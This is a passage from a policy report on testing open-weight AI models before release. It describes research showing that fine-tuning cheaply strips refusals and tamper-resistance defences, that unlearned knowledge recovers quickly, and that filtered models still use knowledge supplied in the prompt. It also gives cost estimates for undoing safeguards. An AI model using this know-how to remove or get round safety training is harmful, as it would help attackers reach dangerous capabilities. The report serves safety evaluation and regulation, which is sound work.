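A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples. This later training mostly changes which answer the model gives and leaves its knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Someone who removes the refusals therefore doesn't have to teach the model the subject itself, such as biology.

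Unlearning, which tries to erase a topic from a finished model, has much the same weakness. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared a leading unlearning method with filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they fine-tuned the unlearned model on medical text, its errors fell steeply almost at once. Models pretrained on little medical text improved more gradually. The sudden recovery suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

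Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard too, because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping its refusals. If a company trains a model on its customer-service records, the training adjusts whatever weights help with that task, including some that the refusals depend on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed a similar effect with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of a dangerous topic. Fine-tuning the protected model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology quickly disabled the protection.

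A business could therefore weaken a model's safeguards by accident and pass the weakened model on to its customers. A regulator could check for this cheaply by fine-tuning each covered model on ordinary text and repeating the refusal tests.

### Training a model to resist modification

During safety training, some safeguard developers simulate attempts to undo the model's refusals and adjust the model so that those attempts fail. This approach is appealing because a developer could apply it to a finished model without repeating the expensive pretraining.

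Defences against modification have done badly in independent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full, convincing compliance). Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of modification while keeping at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. One defence lowered the highest compliance score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the general knowledge test, against about 45% for the undefended one. The main tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters. In a few further trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify.

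The 90% condition matters because fine-tuning can also damage a model. Without the condition, one fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests, but its score on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its compliance would have been of little use. A durability test that ignored this damage could fail a model because of a fine-tuned version that no attacker would want.

Hossain and colleagues found that some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack with few training steps and little harmful data. In one case, a defence cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defences failed against the full-strength attack. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, but outside testers have typically needed no more than several hundred to break them. This is another reason to have outsiders approve the attack plan.

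### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and amount of training, but some learned from filtered data and one from the full dataset, so differences between them can be attributed to the filter.

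The filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms connected with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and passed documents with at least two matches to a classifier. The classifier, a small language model trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checked whether each document was really about a dangerous topic. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They accepted losing many harmless documents to miss fewer dangerous ones.

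The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, with no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

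The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, more than ten times what the best safeguards applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

The protection from filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

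O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This argument works well for single facts but is less convincing for a model that can search by itself, read hundreds of papers and use them to explain why an experiment failed. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its worst-case tests, and filtering would have to work under those conditions.

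### Why OpenAI's data reduction did little

OpenAI had also reduced dangerous material in the training data for gpt-oss by reusing a filter for weapons-related content from an earlier model and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cut. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than would be expected from its general ability.

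Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing a subject from it. Suppose that a fact appears in *n* documents and the developer removes each one independently with probability *r*. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − rⁿ

If a fact appears in ten documents, randomly removing half of the data leaves at least one copy 99.9% of the time, while a filter that catches 99% of such documents leaves a copy about 10% of the time. A model may need several copies to learn a fact reliably, but halving the data still leaves many copies of anything widely published.

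The comparison was also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI compared two different models, so other differences in their training could have hidden a small effect of the cut. gpt-oss is also a much stronger reasoner than the 6.9-billion-parameter models, so it may be able to work out some test answers from general biology that a weaker model would have had to recall.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the two results that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it. They add that developers often don't report basic details, such as how much data they removed. A regulator should therefore give a developer no credit for merely stating that it filtered its data. It should ask what share of the relevant material the developer removed, how it checked for missed documents, and how the model performed after fine-tuning.

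Wallace and colleagues also suggest that if halving the biology data barely reduced the model's ability, an attacker who adds more may not gain much quickly either. That may be true, but it is reassuring only if the model's existing ability is safe.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. In earlier studies, filtering toxic writing out of training data did not consistently make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge of software flaws, and much of it overlaps with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question. A filter strict enough to make a model bad at hacking could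 also make it bad at coding, which is much of what people want these models for.

### Stronger filters and their price

In 2026, Rathi and Radford made filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases on a topic instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the useful text around them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model would be with 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they filtered whole documents, the ratio was about 1/30. They could still train the more precisely filtered models to refuse medical questions, which answers the concern that a model has to know about a danger to refuse it.

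Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined data filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data, then periodically interrupted pretraining to train the model to be worse at predicting some of them. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone to restore the model's ability to predict medical text. But this was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

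With filtering alone, the figure was 0.1 million tokens, about 1/3,000 of what the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The models and filters differed, but differences in how recovery was measured probably explain much of the gap. Matching an unfiltered model at predicting medical text may take little more than the right vocabulary and style, while answering questions requires specific facts. The same model could therefore pass or fail a durability standard that doesn't define recovery.

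Research on specialised biological models gives the clearest estimate of what it costs to undo a safeguard by fine-tuning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences from which they had removed all viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the ability to predict viral proteins. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one advanced AI chip and cost $47 to $79. Most of the sequences are public, so an attacker would save the expense of collecting them.

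| Study | Largest model tested for durability | Safeguard | Amount of fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Document filtering | Up to 305 million tokens | Withstood it on biology questions |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | Medical text prediction recovered |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Removal of viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing | Viral protein prediction recovered |

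Researchers don't yet agree on whether filtering will be more durable in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovering the filtered capabilities took more resources in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so either trend would have to hold far beyond the tested range to apply to it.

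### Removable modules

A filtered model lacks the removed information for all users, including vaccine researchers. To offer those researchers a version that has it, a developer would have to train a second model. Modular training aims to produce both versions in one training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that AE Studio, a technology company, developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of extra parameters, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the general parameters learn from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can later largely remove that knowledge by deleting the module.

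In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, with little effect on general performance. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When only half of the data had subject labels, GRAM limited performance on the excluded subjects more than filtering did. On those subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for GRAM. That could help a developer that cannot label everything correctly.

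A developer could publish the weights without the modules and offer the complete model to approved users through a hosted service. It would have to delete the modules from the published files rather than just switch them off, since anyone with the weights could turn them back on. It would also have to protect the complete model from theft. Amodei mentioned this safety research in Anthropic's July statement.

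There is little evidence on durability. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with about 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data or computing. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

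*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses the problem of later training in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised groups of parameters. Many leading open models use this design. The method concentrates hazardous knowledge in certain experts and keeps sending related text to them during later training, so that new hazardous knowledge collects there too. The developer then removes those experts from the public version. The method is a better fit than GRAM for the models a mandate would cover, but an attacker could still try to restore the removed knowledge by training the remaining experts.

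### Writing a durability standard

The simplest standard would require a safeguard to survive a fixed number of fine-tuning steps, but a regulator should also specify the number of tokens, because the amount of data in each step can vary. The *Deep Ignorance* tests used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step, so 10,000 steps came to roughly 300 million tokens. With one passage per step, the same number of steps would cover about 20 million.

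Tokens can be converted into money with the formula used earlier for training compute. Fine-tuning a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for OpenAI's adversary, this would take about nine hours and cost $22. Maiwald and colleagues estimated about $50 from the running time reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Either way, a safeguard that survives 10,000 steps may cost less than $100 to test to its limit. A model that used 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 14 times as much computing, which would cost a few hundred dollars, and running it on many chips at once would add difficulty.

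O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment, software and skill to run thousands. Requiring safeguards to withstand 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 therefore excludes few attackers.

Good data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues report that they took their fine-tuning text and test questions from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity materials that cost more than $200,000 to make. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly dangerous data could be harder still to get. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and attackers could spend less if they can generate useful examples with a more capable model.

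A standard could combine these quantities. With illustrative figures, it might require that a model stay below the danger threshold after any fine-tuning that uses

- up to $1 million of computing, with at least one run of 300 million tokens;
- all relevant public data and up to $200,000 of specially made data;
- search tools and documents supplied in the prompt.

The regulator would count only modified versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's general ability, and someone other than the developer would choose the attack methods. Testers would have to do at least the fine-tuning run of 300 million tokens, and the dollar limits would specify the assumed attacker's budget.

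A small model may be unable to meet a dollar limit, however durable its safeguards are. By the same calculation, training a *Deep Ignorance* model from scratch would cost about $40,000 in computing. No safeguard could raise the cost of restoring the missing knowledge to $1 million, because an attacker could train an unfiltered model for less. This matters little if a model that cheap isn't dangerous anyway. The large models that a mandate is meant to cover are far more expensive to replace, so a durable safeguard would be more useful for them.

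### Whether a safeguard could excuse a failure

No current safeguard could justify releasing a model that fails a worst-case fine-tuning test against a well-funded attacker. Fine-tuning too easily removes refusals and other defences added after pretraining. Data filtering and modular training remove more dangerous knowledge, but researchers have demonstrated them on small models, mostly with harmless substitutes for that knowledge. Reversing these methods has also taken few resources where researchers have measured it.

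If evaluators fine-tune a model with its safeguards in place, the score already reflects any difficulty the safeguards caused. Giving a developer extra credit for filtering its training data after the model fails would count the same protection twice. The developer would do better to filter the data more strictly, retrain the model and submit the new version. If that version stays below the danger threshold after the same fine-tuning, it passes because it is less capable in the dangerous field.

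A regulator could reasonably give a safeguard more weight if it worried mainly about people with little money, skill or data. In biology, a strict filter might delay such people for some time, especially if the missing information is hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to the models. That could work for experimental results that laboratories haven't yet published, but it would do little about viral sequences already public.

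## How test results decide a release

A worst-case fine-tuning test ends with a score, and a mandate needs a rule for turning that score into a decision. Let *C* be the highest score that evaluators can get from a model on a dangerous task. Under an absolute limit *L*, the developer may publish the weights if

C ≤ L

Under a marginal-risk rule, the developer may publish if the model is not much more dangerous than the best one already available. If that model scores *B* and the permitted margin is *m*, the condition is

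C ≤ B + m

Either rule can be the stricter. Suppose *L* is 60 points on a hacking test and *m* is 3. If the best available model scores 70, a new model that scores 72 fails the absolute limit but passes the marginal-risk rule. If the best available model scores 40, a new model that scores 50 passes the absolute limit but fails the marginal-risk rule.

To set an absolute limit, a regulator has to decide how much capability is dangerous, usually with little evidence. A marginal-risk rule is appealing largely because it seems to avoid that decision, but the regulator must still decide which models count as available, and that choice matters a great deal.

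### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known framework for assessing how much open models add to the risk of misuse. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, and a few worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete.

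They also analyzed two risks themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images of real people, because people were already making them with open image models that could run on a phone. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By November 2026, British officials were reporting that attackers used cheap open models. A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly, so a regulator would have to repeat the analysis for each release.

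Kapoor and colleagues warned that their method is "not a complete framework for making release decisions". It does not weigh the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one, and it cannot account for risks nobody has foreseen. They wanted developers to be open about their safety practices and governments to fund independent research. They said policymakers could consider further measures if that research found significant marginal risks, but they did not recommend mandatory testing. An earlier brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, had warned that licensing would probably harm developers of open models disproportionately, and *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (2024) raised the same concern in *Science*.

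The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, went further in a 2024 report on open weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* found that the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public where possible. It also wanted audits of certain closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, because the best closed models indicate what open ones will soon be able to do.

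NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a closed model gains an ability and when an open model matches it. Before open models caught up, officials would choose early-warning indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and plan their responses. They would restrict weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. With open models three to eight months behind in 2026, a government that starts writing its thresholds when a closed model first shows an alarming ability will probably finish too late.

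The government never put most of this in place. President Biden ordered the report in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Zhang notes that officials have recognised restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them.

### How a marginal-risk rule drifts

A marginal-risk rule can permit a large increase in danger through a series of small ones. If each release may exceed the best available model by *m* points, and every developer uses the full allowance, then after *n* releases the best available score is

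Bₙ = B₀ + n × m

If the best released model scores 50 points and each new release may beat the previous best by 3, five releases can raise the top score to 65. At one release every two months, this takes ten months. Each developer will have obeyed the rule and can truthfully say that its model added little. An absolute limit of 60 would have stopped the fourth release, which scores 62.

The choice of comparison model can matter even more than the margin. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, published with the weights, gives scores for several models on two hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks.

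| Comparison model | GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym | GLM-5.3's lead on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 7.3 points | 30.0 points |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 4.5 points | 22.2 points |
| Fable 5 (closed) | 0.7 points | −23.6 points |

With a margin of 3 points, GLM-5.3 would fail both tests if the baseline were Kimi K3 and pass both if it were Fable 5. But nobody can download Fable 5, and Anthropic offers the version without cyber safeguards, Mythos 5, only to vetted organisations. Kapoor and colleagues rightly say that analysts should not assume closed services are safe, since their safeguards can fail too. A regulator could allow for this by measuring what an attacker can get out of the closed service with its filters on, and using that score as the baseline.

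The regulator could stop the drift by freezing the baseline at B₀, the score of the best open model available on a certain date. Every later release would then face the same absolute limit of B₀ + 3 points. This has some advantage over a limit chosen from first principles, because people have already lived with models at the baseline level and have some idea of how much harm they do.

### When an equal model is already available

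The best argument for a marginal-risk rule is that blocking one model achieves little if people can already download another just as dangerous. Suppose the limit is 60, a model that scores 70 is already public, and a second developer wants to publish another that scores 70. After a refusal, attackers could still use the first model, but researchers and businesses would lose a second one that might have been cheaper or better suited to their work.

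Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. This is likely to happen often. If the rules treat the first release as permission for similar ones, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

The argument also assumes that the two models are interchangeable. If the second one reaches the same score on a tenth of the hardware, many more people can run it, so its release adds risk. Its release also adds risk if it is much easier to fine-tune.

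A reasonable compromise would be to keep the absolute limit but let a developer publish a model that exceeds it if the developer shows that an open-weight model at least as dangerous, and as cheap to run and modify, is already public. This exception would allow no margin above the public model, so repeated use would not raise the highest public score. In the example, the developer with a score of 70 could publish, but a developer with a score of 73 could not. Because test scores are uncertain, the regulator should ask for good evidence that the new model is no more dangerous, not just a failure to find a difference. For a fair comparison, evaluators would also have to give the older model the same worst-case training.

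### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The most detailed attempt to write release rules for open-weight models is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It does not use a single score. It asks developers to consider four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will run the model;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
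- the enabling capability, meaning what a well-resourced person could get the model to do after fine-tuning;
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable in two years, if software makers have fixed the flaws it can exploit or DNA suppliers have begun screening their orders. A fixed limit on capability would not reflect these changes unless someone revised it.

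Tse and colleagues recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. The reasoning is easiest to see with some invented figures. Write the expected number of successful attacks as

attempts × share that get past the controls × chance of success

Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse a model. If the developer's filters and bans stop 95% of them, 500 get through. If the weights are public, all 10,000 get through. For the open model to lead to no more successful attacks than the closed one, each attempt must be 20 times less likely to succeed, so the model must be less capable.

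The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for versions others might make from it, including ones without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with additional measures, so the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the model has crossed a defined red line, such as a level of help with biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release. If a model is found to be in the red zone after its weights are public, only hosting sites, security teams and others outside the company can still respond.

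The framework is stricter about modified versions than most developers currently are, and it includes worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step. But it leaves to judgement how much lower the thresholds for open models should be and how to combine the four dimensions. It also recommends only light measures, such as simplified evaluation, for models well below the best closed ones. That recommendation has the same weakness as a "state of the art" threshold.

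Three of the framework's eight named contributors work for Z.ai, which would have to follow it and whose models are the best at hacking among those from open developers. Their experience with release decisions makes the framework more practical. Their involvement is also a reason for caution, because the framework leaves the release decision to the developer and cites Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

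### Staged release and the case of GLM-5.3

In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people might use the model to write phishing emails. It released a family of GPT-2 models gradually, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. This produced evidence from real public use, but OpenAI could not take back what it released at each stage.

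Z.ai used a different method with GLM-5.3, giving the same model first to security partners and then to users of its hosted service. It planned to publish the weights about two weeks after the announcement. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

The card for the downloadable model, which has 753 billion parameters, lists 16 benchmarks, including three on hacking, but no results from the safety evaluation. Outsiders can't tell from the card what the security partners tried, whether they fine-tuned the model, or what result would have made Z.ai withhold the weights. The hacking scores on the card are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, which suggests that any changes made during the delay did little to reduce the model's abilities.

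Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the weights when someone downloads them, and Anthropic's researchers removed it within weeks. The restriction on sensitive functions also does not apply to people running their own copies, and Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how they used or modified the model.

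Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. He took it as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. He is well informed but has a stake in the matter, since his employer later wrote the framework with Z.ai and he commented on it before publication. As far as the public knows, Z.ai alone decided when to move from one stage to the next.

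A mandate could improve on this by attaching conditions to each stage. For example, a developer could publish the weights once maintainers had repaired most of the serious flaws its partners found, instead of after a fixed two weeks. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Thinking Machines, an American AI lab, also favours staged release with help for defenders. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company calls safe open-weight models "public goods" and says it is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

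### Whether 30 days is long enough

The voluntary American review reportedly lasts up to 30 days. That is probably long enough for standard tests but too short for a full worst-case test that starts from scratch.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 through its hosted service and published results seven days after the launch. They called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. CAISI finished a much fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release, with the weights available throughout. An assessment like that would fit into 30 days, but CAISI tested the model's safeguards with manipulative prompts, which takes less time than training the model to be dangerous.

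A worst-case test has more steps, and some cannot start until others finish. Suppose evaluators need five days to agree on the adversary and the plan, five to remove the refusals and add tools, fourteen for specialist training and ten to measure the results, for a total of 34 days. If the model fails, the developer will want to change it and have it tested again, which could take another few weeks. These figures are guesses, and too few such tests are on record to improve them much.

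Some of this work can start earlier. Evaluators can prepare tasks and training data before a model arrives, and a developer can submit a nearly finished version while it completes the rest. Evaluators could also reuse earlier work when a new model is an update of an old one. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from later training. Skipping the new test would still be risky, because Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in training, tools or the form of release.

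A sensible schedule might give evaluators 30 days with each covered model to run standard tests, remove its refusals and add tools. Models that scored close to the limit would get another 30 days for specialist training, and the rest could be released. The law also has to specify what happens if the evaluators miss the deadline. Automatic approval would let a dangerous model through because an agency was short of staff, while an automatic block would let the agency stop a release by doing nothing. Since publication is irreversible, a block seems the better default, provided it is short and a court can end it.

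### After a failed test

The mildest consequence of failing a test is a delayed release. A three-month delay makes more sense for a model that is good at hacking than for one that could help someone make a virus, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can develop a vaccine.

A regulator could instead let the developer offer the model only through a hosted service, which NTIA describes as less extreme than a complete ban. Users would still get most of what the model can do, but hospitals and others that must keep data on their own machines might have to do without it. A hosted model can also still be unsafe. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot was still its only host, and the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits. A model that fails as an open release should therefore have to pass a separate test of its hosted safeguards. Small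 developers may not be able to afford a hosted service, in which case this option amounts to a refusal.

Finally, the regulator can refuse release in any form. NTIA thought that restrictions on access would heavily burden open development and should require significant evidence. Defences improve and equally capable models appear, so a refusal should expire after perhaps six months unless the regulator renews it.

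It would be better for evaluators to report the scores and for a public official to make the final decision by applying a limit that the regulator had set in advance. The developer is the wrong party to decide, because it gains from publishing while others bear much of the harm. The evaluators are not ideal either, since they may become reluctant to report a borderline result that they know will block a product. In the United States, the official would probably need new powers. NTIA suggested that restrictions might be possible under existing law, such as the Export Administration Act, or through new legislation, but did not examine the question in detail.

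A developer should be able to appeal on the grounds that the evaluators made a mistake, that an equivalent model is already public, or that it has changed the model since the test. The Senate draft reported by Reuters would allow a challenge in court. Letting the developer publish the weights while the case continues would in effect decide it, so the weights would have to stay private until the ruling. That gives the government an incentive to delay, so the law should require a ruling within weeks and require the government to prove its case.

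### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that forbids publishing a file may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, raised this issue in its comments to NTIA. The objection is most serious for a testing mandate because American courts are much more suspicious of restraints imposed before publication than of penalties imposed afterwards.

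Courts have faced a similar question about software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not make a mathematician get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any ideas it expressed.

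Weights are arguably further from speech than source code is. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. However, researchers do study weights and publish them as part of sharing their results. NTIA left it to the courts to decide which restrictions on weights, if any, affect expressive speech. It expected fewer legal problems for a restriction based on something non-expressive, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control.

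If NTIA is right, the choice of test affects whether a ban would survive in court. A regulator that blocks a model for breaking into a simulated network can cite something the model did. Blocking a model for answering questions about viruses is closer to suppressing information, especially if the answers are in published papers. The government may therefore find a ban hardest to defend in biology, where waiting for evidence of harm is most dangerous. It could strengthen its case by testing whether the model helps people complete practical tasks, and by letting the developer publish its research without the weights.

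A duty to test is easier to defend than a ban because it only delays publication. But a long or open-ended delay can also be a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required state film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and allow prompt review by a court. If courts applied the same standard to weights, an American mandate would need firm deadlines and a fast appeal to be lawful.

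## Who is responsible for modified versions

A release decision applies to one set of weights, but people will soon use modified versions that the regulator never saw. If one of them is more dangerous than the original, a mandate has to specify who should have tested it.

### From the developer to a business user

In a hypothetical case, a large company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and gives it a worst-case fine-tuning test with a budget of $1 million. The highest hacking score the evaluators can get is 58, under the limit of 60, so the company publishes the weights.

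A small security company then spends $20,000 training Heron on hacking exercises so that its staff can check clients' networks. Its version scores 55, and it publishes the result. The company knows what it changed and has a registered address. It could afford a basic test, but a worst-case test would cost about 50 times as much as the training. The developer's test had already covered this version, because evaluators with a far larger budget had failed to get Heron above 58.

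Next, someone using a pseudonym merges the security company's version with another descendant of Heron that is good at writing long programs. Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. The merged model scores 63, although neither of the models it combines scored above 60. The developer's evaluators never tried merging. The person who merged the models may only have wanted a better coding assistant, and probably can't afford a hacking test. A regulator trying to find this person would have to start from a username.

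A hosting site stores the file without changing the model. This makes the model much easier to get, and the site could run automatic tests on popular uploads. Finally, an insurance company downloads the merged model, connects it to a customer database and lets it run commands. The insurer is easy to find and is the only party that can test the complete system with its actual permissions.

Responsibility is hard to assign because the person who modified Heron so that it exceeded the limit is the hardest to find and the least able to test. The developer is the easiest to find, but it ran a proper test.

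### Holding the original developer responsible

One option is to hold the developer responsible for any modification it could have foreseen. A worst-case test helps define "foreseeable" because it specifies a budget and a set of methods. Heron's developer would be responsible for anything a person could do to the model with $1 million and those methods. It would not be responsible for the merge unless the regulator thinks a competent evaluator would have tried merging.

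The developer is also the only party that can act before the weights are public. Tse and colleagues give another reason to keep the developer responsible, at least for flaws present at release. When many products depend on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can make them all fail together. Finding that flaw once takes the developer much less work than it would take every customer to look for it.

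Under ordinary product law, a manufacturer is not usually liable for harm from a product that the buyer has altered, though some American courts make an exception for alterations the manufacturer should have expected. Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, criticised an earlier form of New York's RAISE Act for concentrating liability in developers "despite their limited ability to predict and mitigate downstream risks". He would prefer to place duties on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, or on the whole supply chain.

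Holding responsible whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost doesn't always favour the developer. Developers can now expect people to remove a popular model's refusals, and those who do it for criminal purposes will not take precautions. The developer can then prevent the harm at the lowest cost, by testing the model without refusals. When someone merges two models, the same principle places responsibility on the person who chose them, who may be unable to pay for a test or the damage.

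A developer might try to pass on its responsibility with a licence that forbids dangerous uses. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A licence can give the developer grounds to sue violators it can identify, but a licence cannot replace a test.

### The European rule for modifiers

The European Union makes some modifiers responsible for their own versions. Under the July 2025 guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a company or person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For Heron, the line is

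⅓ × (3 × 10²⁵) = 10²⁵ operations

That much computing costs about $17 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for OpenAI's adversary. The table compares the line with several changes people might make to Heron, assuming it has about a trillion parameters.

| Change to Heron | Operations | Share of the line | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging its weights with another model's | About 3 × 10¹² | Almost none | Under $1 |
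| A cheap fine-tune to remove refusals | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% | $500 |
| The security company's training | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.1% | $20,000 |
| The worst-case fine-tuning test | 5.8 × 10²³ | 6% | $1 million |
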